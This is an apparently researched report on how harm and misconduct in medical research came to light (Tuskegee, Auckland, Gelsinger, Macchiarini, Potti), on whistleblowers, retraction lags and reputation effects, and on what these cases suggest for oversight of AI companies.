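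| Gene therapy trial, Pennsylvania | September 1999, after milder reactions in earlier volunteers | Those earlier reactions | September 1999 | January 2000: regulator halts the institute's trials | The university told regulators, and a newspaper told the public |
| Plastic windpipes, Stockholm | 2011 | 2014 | November 2014 | March 2016: the surgeon's dismissal | Four colleagues, then journalists |

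### Tuskegee: 36 years in the medical journals

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to study untreated syphilis in black men. CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* counts 399 men with the disease and 201 without. Doctors told the men that they were being treated for "bad blood", gave them tonics and aspirin, and described a diagnostic spinal tap as a "special treatment", according to a chronology by the Milbank Memorial Fund (2022). The fund itself paid for the men's burials so that their families would agree to autopsies.

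The Public Health Service also kept the men from getting real treatment. In the early 1940s it gave the local draft board a list of 256 men whom it did not want the army to treat. Penicillin was generally available by about 1953, but the doctors never offered it. Brandt (1978) estimates in *Racism and Research* that at least 28 men, and perhaps more than 100, died directly of syphilis.

The detection lag was almost zero because the doctors had set out to observe harm. Their first paper, in 1936, reported that only 16% of the infected men had no signs of illness, compared with 61% of the uninfected men. Watson (1985) counts 13 such progress reports in major medical journals up to 1973. Any doctor who read them could have objected from 1936 onwards, so the response lag was about 36 years.

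The Tuskegee papers are strong evidence that publication by itself does not bring scrutiny. They caused almost no uproar, whereas Facebook's paper on its users' emotions caused one 26 days after it appeared. After reading a 1964 Tuskegee paper, a young cardiologist named Irwin Schatz wrote to its senior author that he was "utterly astounded", in a letter that UAMS (2015) reprints. A researcher attached a note to the letter saying that nobody else had complained and that she did not intend to reply, according to Civil Beat's *Hawaii Dr. Irwin Schatz stand against racism resonates decades later* (2013).

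The readers were probably part of the reason. Medical journals reached doctors, many of whom shared the researchers' belief that poor black men would never seek treatment anyway. The men and their families were unlikely to see the papers. The papers also reported the illness and death without revealing the full deception. One from 1955 explained the men's low use of penicillin by their "stoicism" and suspicion of hospitals. As Brandt points out, it didn't mention that the men thought government doctors were already treating them.

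Peter Buxtun, who traced syphilis patients for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, heard a colleague talking about the Tuskegee study in the coffee room. He asked the CDC, which by then ran the study, for its documents, and it sent him about ten reports. According to *Tuskegee Truth Teller*, a profile by the bioethicist Carl Elliott in The American Scholar, Buxtun wrote to the head of the venereal disease division in November 1966 to ask whether the men knew what the study was. Four months later officials summoned him to Atlanta, where John Cutler, one of the study's doctors, told him angrily that the men were volunteers. Buxtun read aloud in reply from one of Cutler's own reports, which said that the men would not have cooperated without the burial money. The published reports had not alarmed other readers, but Buxtun was able to use them as evidence against the study.

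After a second letter from Buxtun, the CDC called in outside experts in February 1969. They met for three hours and ten minutes and advised the CDC to continue the Tuskegee study. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) criticised the meeting for being too short and for including too few people from outside medicine. The government continued the study even though it was by then sending guidelines on the protection of human subjects to every institution that received its research grants.

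The study's scientific value became a reason to prolong it. One expert said, "You will never have another study like this; take advantage of it." In 1970 a CDC official wrote that nothing learned from the study would prevent or cure a single case of infectious syphilis, but still recommended continuing it.

Buxtun left for law school and kept telling people about the study. One reporter he approached over dinner turned him away. In 1972 Edith Lederer, a junior reporter at the Associated Press, asked to borrow and copy the documents. Her bureau chief wanted a more experienced reporter to write the story, so Lederer sent the material to Jean Heller in Washington. Heller's story, the first newspaper article on the study, appeared on 25 July. The government appointed a panel the next month and ended the study in November, about four months after Heller's story and 36 years after the first journal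 article.

### Auckland: a warning on the day of approval

Herbert Green, a professor at National Women's Hospital in Auckland, New Zealand, believed that carcinoma in situ, a patch of abnormal cells on the cervix, rarely became invasive cancer. Most specialists thought it often did, so they removed it. On 20 June 1966, Green asked his colleagues to let him leave it in place in women under 35 and monitor the women with smears and small biopsies.

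Bill McIndoe, who examined the cervixes of Green's patients under magnification, wrote a memo for the same meeting warning that Green's small biopsies could miss cancers and that delay would put women at risk. According to Sandra Coney's *Timeline of the Enquiry*, the hospital's medical committee approved the study later that day. Coney co-wrote the magazine article that eventually exposed the study, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account quotes extensively from hospital documents and the judge's report.

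By the end of 1969, three of the women had developed invasive cancer. The judge later concluded that Green should have seen by then that the study was dangerous. Green instead argued that women who developed invasive cancer must have had it from the start, which allowed him to leave them out of his results. He went on publishing papers that reported little or no harm. At Tuskegee the journals had printed evidence of harm that readers ignored, whereas Green's readers never got the evidence. (Some were suspicious anyway. At a congress in 1969, foreign specialists asked McIndoe how Green achieved such results.)

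In October 1973 McIndoe and a pathologist, Jock McLean, formally complained, giving details of individual patients. The hospital's superintendent helped them take the complaint to the regional hospital board, whose chief medical officer sent it back to the hospital's own medical committee. That committee appointed three of the hospital's doctors to investigate. Another doctor had refused to serve, saying that local staff had had years to prejudge the issue and that specialists from another hospital should investigate.

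The three investigators started work in mid-1975, some 20 months after the complaint reached the board. They examined 13 women, all of whom had developed invasive cancer. They decided that doctors had followed the 1966 policy in 12 cases, even though only three of the 13 women were under the agreed age limit. They said the trial's outcome was outside their terms of reference, so they did not ask whether patients were in danger.

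McIndoe, McLean and two colleagues published their own analysis in 1984. Invasive cancer later developed in 1.5% of the 817 women whose smears had returned to normal after treatment, and in 22% of the 131 whose smears had stayed abnormal. The hospital's committees did not visibly react, and the dean of the medical school had not read the paper.

Coney and Phillida Bunkle then told the story in the June 1987 issue of *Metro*, a general-interest magazine. The government set up an inquiry within ten days, according to the Women's Health Council's *The Cartwright Inquiry*. Silvia Cartwright, the judge who led it, reported on 5 August 1988. She wrote that the article had "achieved in a few days what his colleagues could not".

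Some people still dispute her findings. The historian Linda Bryder argued in 2009 that Green had been treating patients conservatively at a time of real medical disagreement, not running an experiment. An earlier court challenge ended in 1990, when a neighbour of Green's who had helped bring it accepted that her grounds had no substance. Green's 1966 proposal also makes it hard to call the work ordinary care, because its stated aim was to prove that the condition was not a forerunner of cancer.

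Of the 81 women Cartwright interviewed, only one had known that she was part of a study. Most had no complaints, and Cartwright concluded that they knew too little about their condition to have grounds for any. Patients are often the first to notice harm, but these women would have taken repeated biopsies as a sign of careful treatment. The study's records eventually helped to expose it. Green kept track of his patients to complete his data, and their smears and biopsies accumulated in the laboratories of the two doctors who objected.

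The Auckland case is also some of the best evidence that a researcher's reputation can protect him from scrutiny. Doctors who had attended the 1966 meeting told the inquiry that they had deferred to Green's superior knowledge. Peter Mullins, a statistician, thought some of Green's analyses were worthless but did them anyway because "he was the professor". Reputation is hard to separate from rank here, because Green was senior to most of the people who doubted him and Mullins had to work for him.

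### Jesse Gelsinger: one death and 652 missing reports

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and medicines kept it under control. On 13 September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. They were testing whether the treatment was safe and did not expect it to cure him. He died four days later. The university told regulators and stopped the trial, and *The Washington Post* reported the death on 29 September.

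The speed of discovery is little evidence of how well the safeguards worked, because the death of a healthy-looking teenager four days after an infusion is hard to overlook. The safeguards had already failed to catch subtler warnings. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have paused the trial. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar virus. James Wilson, who led the institute, also had a financial stake in a company that could profit from the work. In January 2000 the FDA halted all of the institute's gene therapy trials. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital together paid just over $1 million to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

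The death also led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US government medical research, to ask researchers who had used the same type of virus in other trials for a list of all their serious adverse events. They reported 691. The NIH had previously been told of only 39 of these, or fewer than 6%, although its rules required researchers to report such events immediately.

Not all of the other 652 serious adverse events were injuries from gene therapy. The term covers any death, hospital stay or similar setback during a trial, whatever its cause, and many of the volunteers had advanced cancer. Some researchers had also reported events to the FDA, which kept such reports confidential, but not to the NIH, which discussed them in public. In those cases the failure was more in disclosing the events than in detecting them, but it still meant that other researchers who used the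 virus could not learn from the reports.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen let economists estimate how much fraud normally goes unnoticed. Gelsinger's death did something similar for gene therapy, because it brought sudden scrutiny to trials he had not been part of. Officials could count the missing reports only because each trial had a list of volunteers and a record of what happened to them.

### Paolo Macchiarini: cleared, then convicted

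Paolo Macchiarini was a surgeon who replaced damaged windpipes with plastic ones seeded with the patient's own stem cells. The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, whose professors choose the Nobel Prize winners in medicine, recruited him in 2010. He gave plastic windpipes to three patients at its university hospital in 2011 and 2012. A paper in *The Lancet* in November 2011 presented the first operation as a success. All three patients later died, and the first death was in March 2012.

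The hospital stopped the operations in 2013 without a public explanation. In 2014 four of its doctors, Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Oscar Simonson, compared Macchiarini's papers with the patients' records. They told the institute that he had made the results look far better than they were. *The New York Times* reported the accusations in November 2014.

Press coverage led the institute to ask an outside professor, Bengt Gerdin, to investigate. In May 2015 he found that Macchiarini had committed misconduct, but three months later the institute's head, Anders Hamsten, overruled him and cleared the surgeon. *The Lancet* published an editorial supporting Macchiarini.

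In January 2016 Swedish television broadcast *The Experiments*, a documentary series that showed what had happened to the patients. Hamsten resigned within weeks, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March, about 16 months after the first press report. A district court convicted him in 2022 over one patient and gave him a suspended sentence. In 2023 an appeal court convicted him of gross assault against all three and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

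The explanation that a researcher's reputation protected him from scrutiny fits Karolinska better than Auckland, because Karolinska's leaders rejected an independent expert's finding against Macchiarini. They may have been protecting the institute's reputation as much as his, since they had recruited him and publicised his work.

Macchiarini had no ethics committee approval for the operations. His defenders described them as emergency care for patients who had no alternative, though he published the results as scientific advances. Two official inquiries rejected this defence in 2016, and the appeal court found that none of the three patients had been in an emergency. The doctors at Tuskegee and in Auckland knew they were doing research but let the patients think it was care. In Stockholm, as with DeepMind's Streams app, the organisation itself called the work care and so avoided the review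 that might have stopped it.

### Why so few colleagues speak up

Retaliation is the usual explanation for silence, and there is good evidence that it happens. Elliott cites a 2010 study of 216 corporate frauds in which more than 82% of the named employees who reported fraud lost their jobs, left under pressure or suffered in some other way. In a survey of nurses who had reported misconduct, 28% had received a formal reprimand. There seem to be no comparable figures for clinical research, but the Stockholm doctors had a similar experience. Their hospital accused them of breaching patients' privacy by reading the records. In 2018 the institute held Grinnemo partly responsible for misconduct because he had co-authored one of the papers, and it criticised the other three doctors.

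Fear is not the only reason people fail to report unethical research. In a Dutch experiment that Elliott describes, an actor playing a scientist asked students to recruit their friends for a sensory deprivation study. He told them that earlier subjects had panicked and hallucinated. The students could object anonymously to a research committee, and the actor left the room while they decided. When the researchers described the situation to other students, more than 96% predicted they would refuse or report him. Among the students who faced the choice, more than three-quarters wrote the recruitment message and only about one in ten reported him.

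Students deciding in a single session are an imperfect model for doctors, who have years to think. But the result suggests that anonymous hotlines, the usual remedy in hospitals, will not be enough, because people defer to authority even when they would face no penalty for objecting.

Buxtun was unusually free of that authority. He was not a doctor, did not plan a career in public health and lived about 2,000 miles from Tuskegee. His superiors in San Francisco were not involved in the study. McIndoe, by contrast, worked beside Green and relied on internal memos for most of two decades. Elliott notes that successful whistleblowers in medical research have often acted in groups, as the doctors in Auckland and Stockholm did.

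### Did the reforms shorten the lags?

The Tuskegee scandal led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974. That year, the department that oversaw the Public Health Service began requiring informed consent and prior IRB review for studies it conducted or funded. New Zealand set up independent ethics committees, a health and disability commissioner and a code of patients' rights after the Cartwright report.

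These reforms mostly prevent harm, or give subjects the knowledge to recognise it. A properly informed Tuskegee subject would have known that he was receiving no treatment and could have left. Review before a study starts can do less about harm that appears later. Cartwright found that the ethics committee at National Women's Hospital did not review existing research projects.

Monitoring boards are meant to fill that gap. In many large trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug, so no doctor can tell whether it is killing people. A small independent board sees the results for both groups as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. In December 2006 a board found that 82 people taking Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial of about 15,000 people the same day. Nobody could have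 detected the difference from individual deaths, because people with heart disease often die of it anyway.

Doctors in a US drug trial must tell the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, about serious adverse events immediately. If a death or life-threatening reaction is unexpected and the drug may well have caused it, the sponsor must report it to the FDA within 7 days of learning of it. For other serious and unexpected reactions, the sponsor has 15 days after deciding that the reaction must be reported. The sponsor must also warn the other doctors testing the drug.

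The 7-day and 15-day limits were already in force when Gelsinger died. The main responses to his death were stricter monitoring plans for gene therapy trials, a new federal office to protect research subjects, and changes that aligned the NIH's reporting rules with the FDA's. Deadlines achieve little if nobody checks for missing reports, as the 39 reports out of 691 show.

Sponsors can also report too much. In 2016 FDA staff published an audit of 160 urgent safety reports about experimental cancer drugs and judged only 22 (14%) informative. The FDA's cancer office had been receiving more than 17,000 such reports a year. A sponsor that sends everything can't be accused of hiding something, but officials may take longer to notice the report that matters.

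No study seems to have measured the three lags before and after these reforms. The four cases can't show whether the lags changed, because the harms developed at different speeds. Syphilis and cervical cancer take years to kill, so the lags at Tuskegee and in Auckland would probably have been longer than those in Gelsinger's case under any rules. The torcetrapib trial is better evidence, since its board detected a harm that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but it is only one trial. Macchiarini's case shows that the reforms can be bypassed, since he operated without the ethics review that Sweden required for research on people.

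### How far AI resembles a clinical trial

A trial has a list of its participants, so Cartwright could give the health minister the names of 140 women who needed to be traced, and the NIH could ask researchers what had happened to each volunteer. A company with a chatbot may have a list of accounts, but it usually doesn't know which users followed bad advice or became ill afterwards. People may not know that an algorithm was involved in turning them down for a loan.

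Researchers also keep medical records on each trial subject and often have a comparison group. McIndoe and his colleagues needed both to show that 22% of one group developed cancer, compared with 1.5% of the other. AI companies keep extensive records too, and they can search them quickly. Anthropic needed only two days to search its test runs for incidents, far less time than a hospital would need to review as many patients' files. But these logs record what the model did, so a log of a conversation about medicines doesn't show what happened after the user took them.

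Finally, a trial has a named investigator who is responsible for its conduct. In his 1966 proposal, Green accepted "complete responsibility for whatever happens". This didn't protect his patients, but it meant that McIndoe knew whom to confront and the inquiry knew whose decisions to examine. Responsibility for an AI product is usually divided among the teams that train the model, test it and build the product, and sometimes also a separate company that deploys it.

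Most AI deployments lack all three of these features. A rule requiring reports within 7 or 15 days would therefore work less well for AI than for drugs unless somebody also had to look for harm. Real-world tests under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act are closer to trials, because they have a plan, consenting subjects and a responsible provider.

The medical cases are more directly relevant to whistleblower protection. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. McIndoe, whose work included checking Green's patients for cancer, might have met a similar test. Buxtun probably would not have, because he worked on another programme and learned of the study by chance. He would have needed a more general law, such as California's protection for any employee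 who reports a breach of the law, and in 1966 it was not clear that the Tuskegee study had broken any law.

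## How does scientific misconduct come to light, and does reputation delay it?

Most known scientific frauds came to light because somebody close to the research spoke up. Reputation can delay the response to such warnings. At Duke University, statisticians and a medical student warned that a star researcher's cancer tests were unsound, but the university stopped his clinical trials for good only after a newsletter exposed a false claim on his CV. Evidence from peer review and the courts suggests that a good reputation protects people while an accusation is in doubt, but leads to a heavier penalty once guilt is clear. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of AI companies.

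### Who exposes fraud in science and business

Stroebe, Postmes and Spears (2012), in *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science*, examined 40 known cases of fraud and found that whistleblowers with inside information had exposed most of them. Fraud is hard to catch through peer review and replication, the checks by which science is supposed to correct itself. Peer reviewers, who check a paper before publication, normally assume that the experiment happened. When other scientists repeat a published study and fail to get the same result, there are many possible innocent explanations. A colleague may have more direct evidence of fraud, such as knowing that the laboratory never ordered the animals for the experiment.

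Insiders had exposed psychology's three previous big frauds, according to Discover magazine, but an outsider raised the doubts about Dirk Smeesters, a social psychologist at Erasmus University in Rotterdam. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist who did not work with him, noticed that some of his published results were too neat to be plausible. In 2012 a university committee agreed that the results in two papers were statistically very unlikely. Smeesters could not produce the raw data, and he resigned.

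Business has more outside watchers than science. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, read roughly 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies to find out who first exposed it. This is the study behind Elliott's figures on retaliation. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, and journalists and regulators from outside finance revealed 13% each. Auditors revealed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, only 7%. Journalists' share rose to 24% when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

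The contrast with science partly reflects how Dyck and colleagues counted cases. They credited whoever started each fraud's exposure, so for Enron they credited a regional edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower. They also admit that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the outsiders they credited.

Money seems to encourage employees to speak up. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and such fraud is common in healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds in their sample but only 14% of those in other industries. By contrast, they found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who speak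 up but offers them no reward.

Both samples leave out undetected fraud. Stroebe and colleagues used a convenience sample, which tends to favour famous cases. Dyck and colleagues started from shareholder lawsuits and kept only companies with at least $750 million in assets. They also dropped cases that judges dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. Their sample therefore leaves out privately held companies, which include many AI developers.

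Anonymous surveys give some idea of how much scientific fraud goes undetected. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* cites one in which 0.3% of 3,247 US scientists admitted falsifying data. In another, 1.7% of about 2,000 psychologists admitted it, but the researchers estimated the true figure at 9%. These estimates are too far apart to calculate reliably how many frauds escape detection.

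### From publication to retraction

A journal retracts a paper by formally withdrawing it. The time from publication to retraction combines all three lags, which are hard to separate because retraction notices rarely give the date when somebody first had doubts.

Nath and colleagues studied 395 medical papers retracted between 1982 and 2002 and found that journals took longer to retract those involving misconduct than those with honest mistakes, according to *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*. More recent studies cover single fields: *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, *Comprehensive analysis of retracted journal articles in the field of veterinary medicine*, *Retractions in Rheumatology* and *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*. The table converts their results to months.

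| Papers | Misconduct | Error | Type of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, retracted 1982–2002 | 40 | 24 | Mean |
| Nervous system tumours | 28 | 7 | Median |
| Veterinary medicine | 30 | 9 | Median |
| Rheumatology | 18 | 13 | Median |
| Nursing | 17 | 28 | Mean |

Scientists who discover their own mistakes can ask the journal to retract the paper, and Nath and colleagues found that authors were more likely to retract papers with honest errors. A fraudster has a reason to hide the problem, and the university may have to investigate before the journal acts.

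Nursing is the exception because of mass retractions in 2023, when publishers withdrew large batches of papers they suspected came from "paper mills", businesses that sell fake research. Most of the nursing papers withdrawn that year were only about a year old. Once a publisher knows what to look for, it can find many bad papers in one search, as Anthropic did with its test runs.

Retraction can be slow even after a journal has publicly acknowledged a problem. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* identified 40 retracted papers for which the journal had first printed a correction or an expression of concern. The journals took a median of nearly nine more months to retract them.

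There is some evidence that papers in more prestigious journals take longer to be retracted. Among the papers on nervous system tumours, those in the most cited journals were retracted after a median of about 1,200 days, compared with about 725 for those in the least cited. But this may be because prestigious journals publish more laboratory studies, which took much longer to retract than clinical ones. The veterinary study found no link between a journal's citations and the time to retraction.

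These figures cover only papers that journals eventually retracted, so, like the recorded lags for AI incidents, they are probably too short. A rise in retractions does not show that fraud is becoming more common. *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* argues that retraction statistics mainly reflect how well the system detects and corrects misconduct.

### Image checkers and PubPeer

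Volunteers now search published papers for signs of manipulation, often by looking for images that have been reused inappropriately. In 2016 the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues reported on 20,621 biomedical papers that she had examined by eye. About 3.8% contained problematic images, and at least half of those showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Because the search included papers that nobody had complained about, it could find cases that studies of known scandals miss. It would still miss invented numbers and skilfully altered images.

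Software can speed up the search for duplicated images. In 2023 Sholto David, a biologist who checks papers in his spare time, spent months going through hundreds of articles in the journal *Toxicology Reports* and found 63 with suspicious image duplications. A program called Imagetwin then found almost all of these and 41 that he had missed, working two to three times as fast. A program that looks for copies may miss an image that a fraudster generated from scratch.

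Many checkers post their findings on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a published paper, anonymously if they wish. The information scientists José Luis Ortega and Lorena Delgado-Quirós studied 17,244 papers with PubPeer comments. Journals had issued a notice for only 21.5% of the papers that the researchers thought deserved one. Critics can publish a concern on the site within minutes, which shortens the disclosure lag, but journals can ignore the concern for years.

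These tools have not obviously reduced the total time to retraction. In rheumatology, the median was 21 months in 2000–2009 and 17 months in 2020–2023, and the difference was not statistically significant. Better tools may lengthen the recorded time to retraction, because they also uncover problems in old papers.

Outsiders can also sue under the law that rewards whistleblowers. In January 2024 David published a blog post about images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, including some by its leaders. The institute soon sought to retract six papers and correct 31. In December 2025 it agreed to pay the US government $15 million to settle a case David brought over research grants, and he received about $2.6 million.

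### Anil Potti's cancer tests

In 2006 Anil Potti, a cancer researcher at Duke University, and his senior colleague Joseph Nevins announced that they could use the activity of a tumour's genes to predict which chemotherapy drug would work. Duke then began three clinical trials that used such predictions to choose patients' treatment.

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, biostatisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, tried to reproduce the results and could not. Some of the faults were clerical. Lists of genes had slipped by one row, so each entry named the wrong gene. In places, the labels for cells that responded to a drug and cells that resisted it were swapped. A test built on swapped labels could steer patients towards the drug least likely to help them. Potti and Nevins conceded some of the criticism but stood by their findings.

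Bradford Perez, a medical student in the laboratory, had worked out why the tests looked so accurate. Goldberg (2015) published his memo and emails in *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti's Lab*. Researchers normally build a predictor on some samples and test it on others. Perez wrote that the laboratory removed samples that did not fit and then reported the test as a success. If a predictor is right about 60 tumours out of 100, deleting 30 of the 40 failures raises its accuracy from 60% to 86% without improving the predictor.

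Perez asked the laboratory to stop all analysis until someone had independently checked each predictor. He gave up authorship of at least four papers and repeated a year of medical school. One dean, who said Nevins was a personal friend, advised him to take his concerns to Nevins. According to Goldberg, officials persuaded Perez to present the matter as a difference of opinion, and Duke later told a national inquiry that no whistleblower had come forward. Duke replied that it had supported Perez and would have handled many things differently with more complete information.

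| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2007 | The statisticians publish their first critique |
| March–April 2008 | Perez warns the deans and Nevins |
| October 2009 | *The Cancer Letter*, a trade newsletter, covers the dispute; Duke suspends enrolment in the trials |
| Early 2010 | Duke resumes the trials after a review |
| 16 July 2010 | *The Cancer Letter* reports the false scholarship claim; Duke suspends enrolment again within days |
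| November 2010 | Potti resigns; Duke ends two trials, and the third in February 2011 |
| November 2015 | The US government announces its finding of misconduct |

The review that restarted the trials was independent in some respects. Duke brought in outside experts, who had full access to the laboratory. Sally Kornbluth, a senior Duke official, said the university wanted them to feel free to conclude that Potti and Nevins were wrong, according to Duke Chronicle's *Cancer research questioned* (2010). The experts judged the methods "viable and likely to succeed".

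But the reviewers had not seen all the evidence. In November 2009, during the review, Baggerly sent Kornbluth a new report on problems with the data behind two of the tests. *Duke Scandal Timeline* records that Duke showed the report to Nevins, one of the scientists under review, that he asked the university to withhold it from the reviewers, and that Duke agreed.

Potti had claimed in grant applications to be a Rhodes scholar, but the Rhodes Trust had no record of him, the Duke Chronicle reported. The following week, 33 biostatisticians asked the National Cancer Institute to take over the investigation, according to The Cancer Letter (2010). Duke Health announced in November that Potti had resigned and that Nevins had begun retracting their 2006 paper. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) gives the trials' termination dates.

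In all, 117 patients had enrolled. Patients or their families filed eight lawsuits alleging unnecessary and harmful chemotherapy, which Duke settled in 2015 (Dyer, 2015, *Duke University settles lawsuits alleging that patients were harmed in chemotherapy trials*). Later that year, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) stated that Potti had included false data in his research. Potti neither admitted nor denied this.

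### Why a false scholarship mattered more than the statistics

Duke suspended the trials for good about 32 months after the first published critique, but only days after the report about the scholarship. Logically, this seems backwards, because whether Potti had studied at Oxford has no bearing on whether a list of genes had been shifted by one row.

The scholarship was much easier to check than the statisticians' work, because anyone could ask the Rhodes Trust and understand the answer. Only a specialist with a great deal of time could repeat the statistical analysis. Potti and Nevins had also answered each technical objection with a technical reply, so the exchange looked like an ordinary scientific dispute to a dean who could not follow the mathematics.

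The false claim also made honest error a less plausible explanation. Scientists often mislabel data by accident, but few people would claim a Rhodes scholarship by mistake. Goldberg notes that the critics had spoken only of crude errors, and that nobody used the word "misconduct" in public until the scholarship story. The dean had used it in a 2008 email to Perez. Duke had been relying on Potti's word that the data were genuine, and it now had clear evidence that he had lied about something else.

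The statistical work still mattered. If Potti's predictors had been sound, he would probably have lost his job over the false claim while the trials continued. After three years of published criticism, people knew where to look for errors once they stopped trusting him.

It is harder to tell how much of the delay came from Potti's reputation. The ethicist Arthur Caplan told Goldberg that officials may have hoped Perez would go away because of his "lowly status". But Duke also had its own reputation and three ongoing trials to protect, and Nevins had friends among the deans. Duke, like the Karolinska Institute in the case of Paolo Macchiarini, had reasons to defend its researcher even if nobody was in awe of him.

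### How reputation changes a judgement

In an experiment published in 2022, a group led by the economist Jürgen Huber isolated the effect of an author's name by having more than 500 researchers review the same finance paper. Its authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, who was little known. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. The reviewers were judging quality and not looking for fraud, but the result makes it plausible that people also examine an eminent scientist's data less critically.

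The best evidence on companies comes from court cases. In *Order in the Court*, McDonnell and King (2018) analysed 556 jury verdicts in employment discrimination suits against large US companies. They measured a company's status by its score in *Fortune*'s survey of the most admired companies, and controlled for its size and profitability, the type of discrimination and the state.

Companies with high status (one standard deviation above the mean) were about 10% less likely to be found liable than those with low status (one standard deviation below). But when juries did find them liable, the predicted punitive damages were higher, at about $3.1 million for a high-status company and $1.3 million for a low-status one. McDonnell and King call the lower likelihood of liability a "halo effect" and the higher damages a "halo tax". They argue that jurors expect admired companies to behave well and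 feel betrayed when those companies don't.

A reputation specifically as a good employer did not protect companies from being found liable. It was associated with much higher punitive damages, perhaps because the plaintiff's lawyers could use that reputation against the company. If a reputation for safety works the same way, it could raise the punitive damages an AI company faces after an incident without making a finding of liability less likely.

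No set of controls can fully rule out the possibility that admired companies discriminate less or hire better lawyers. The study covers only disputes that reached a jury, so it also cannot show whether prestige delays the first complaint or leads an official to ignore it.

McDonnell and King's own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that the process favours prestigious companies overall. If high status reduces the chance of being found liable by a tenth but more than doubles the punishment, the expected punitive damages are about twice as high. Prestigious companies may still value the lower risk of a damaging verdict more than the money.

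Scientists seem to face a similar penalty. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who did not. After the retraction, other researchers cited the first group's earlier, unretracted papers about 10% less. Eminent scientists suffered a larger drop than others when the retraction was for fraud or misconduct, but not when it was for an honest mistake. Because everyone in the first group had already had a retraction, the study cannot show whether eminent scientists are harder to catch.

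The belief that an eminent scientist's work is more likely to be sound can produce both the delay and the heavier penalty. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that an eminent scientist's work is unsound, and a 25% chance for an unknown scientist. She then receives a warning about each that is ten times as likely if the work is unsound as if it is sound. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to 34% for the eminent scientist and 77% for the unknown one. If she investigates only when the chance is above 50%, she investigates the unknown scientist immediately but waits for a second warning about the eminent one. If both turn out to be frauds, her confidence falls further for the eminent scientist (from 95% to zero) than for the unknown one (from 75% to zero).

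Her caution is reasonable if the eminent scientist earned his reputation through years of sound work, but less so if it rests on something irrelevant or false, such as an invented scholarship. The 50% threshold is also a choice. With patients already in a trial, a 34% chance that the test is wrong would be ample reason to pause.

### When prominence brings investigators

High status can also attract scrutiny. McDonnell and King cite earlier research that found the media and activists watched reputable companies more closely. They also cite a study of the 2009 scandal over British MPs' expenses, in which implicated MPs with high status faced more pressure from journalists and were more likely to leave Parliament.

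The case of the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne shows how both effects can occur together. Commenters on PubPeer had questioned images in some of his papers by 2015, the year before he became president of Stanford University. Little happened until November 2022, when Theo Baker, a student journalist, wrote about the comments in *The Stanford Daily*. The university then commissioned an investigation, which found manipulated data in several papers. It concluded that Tessier-Lavigne had not manipulated the data himself but had failed to correct the record adequately. He announced his resignation in July 2023.

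His standing may have helped the concerns go unanswered for seven years, although journals ignore most PubPeer comments whoever the author is. But his job also gave a student newspaper a reason to investigate him, and it would have had little reason to investigate an obscure neuroscientist at another university.

### Is there evidence about AI companies?

No published study appears to test whether a reputation for safety, a non-profit origin or the name "lab" changes how regulators, journalists or the public treat a warning about an AI company. The nearest evidence is about general trust. In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults about who should develop AI. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and about half in the US military. Confidence was slightly lower in technology companies and in non-profits,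 which then included OpenAI, and lowest in Facebook. The non-profit label therefore gave no clear advantage over technology companies in general, though the word "university" may have helped. The survey is old, and Zhang and Dafoe did not ask how people would react to an accusation.

OpenAI's non-profit origin has in one respect brought it more official scrutiny. Because a charity controlled the company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could review its plan to restructure. In September 2025, after reports of deaths linked to chatbots, they used this power to press OpenAI about the safety of young users. They let the restructuring go ahead in October after OpenAI accepted conditions, some of them about safety. Because their power came from charity law, their scrutiny is weak evidence of whether they trusted the company.

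The 2026 incidents with unreleased models aren't a good test either. No public document seems to show an official setting aside a warning because the developer had a good reputation. The incidents also differed in the harm they caused and in how much each developer disclosed, so comparing the reactions would not isolate the effect of reputation.

Something like the halo tax may have affected Google in 2025. British lawmakers accused it of a "breach of trust" over Gemini 2.5 Pro, basing their complaint on safety pledges the company had made publicly. Such pledges make a company look responsible, but they also give critics a standard to hold it to. Nobody knows how the lawmakers would have treated a similar company that had promised nothing.

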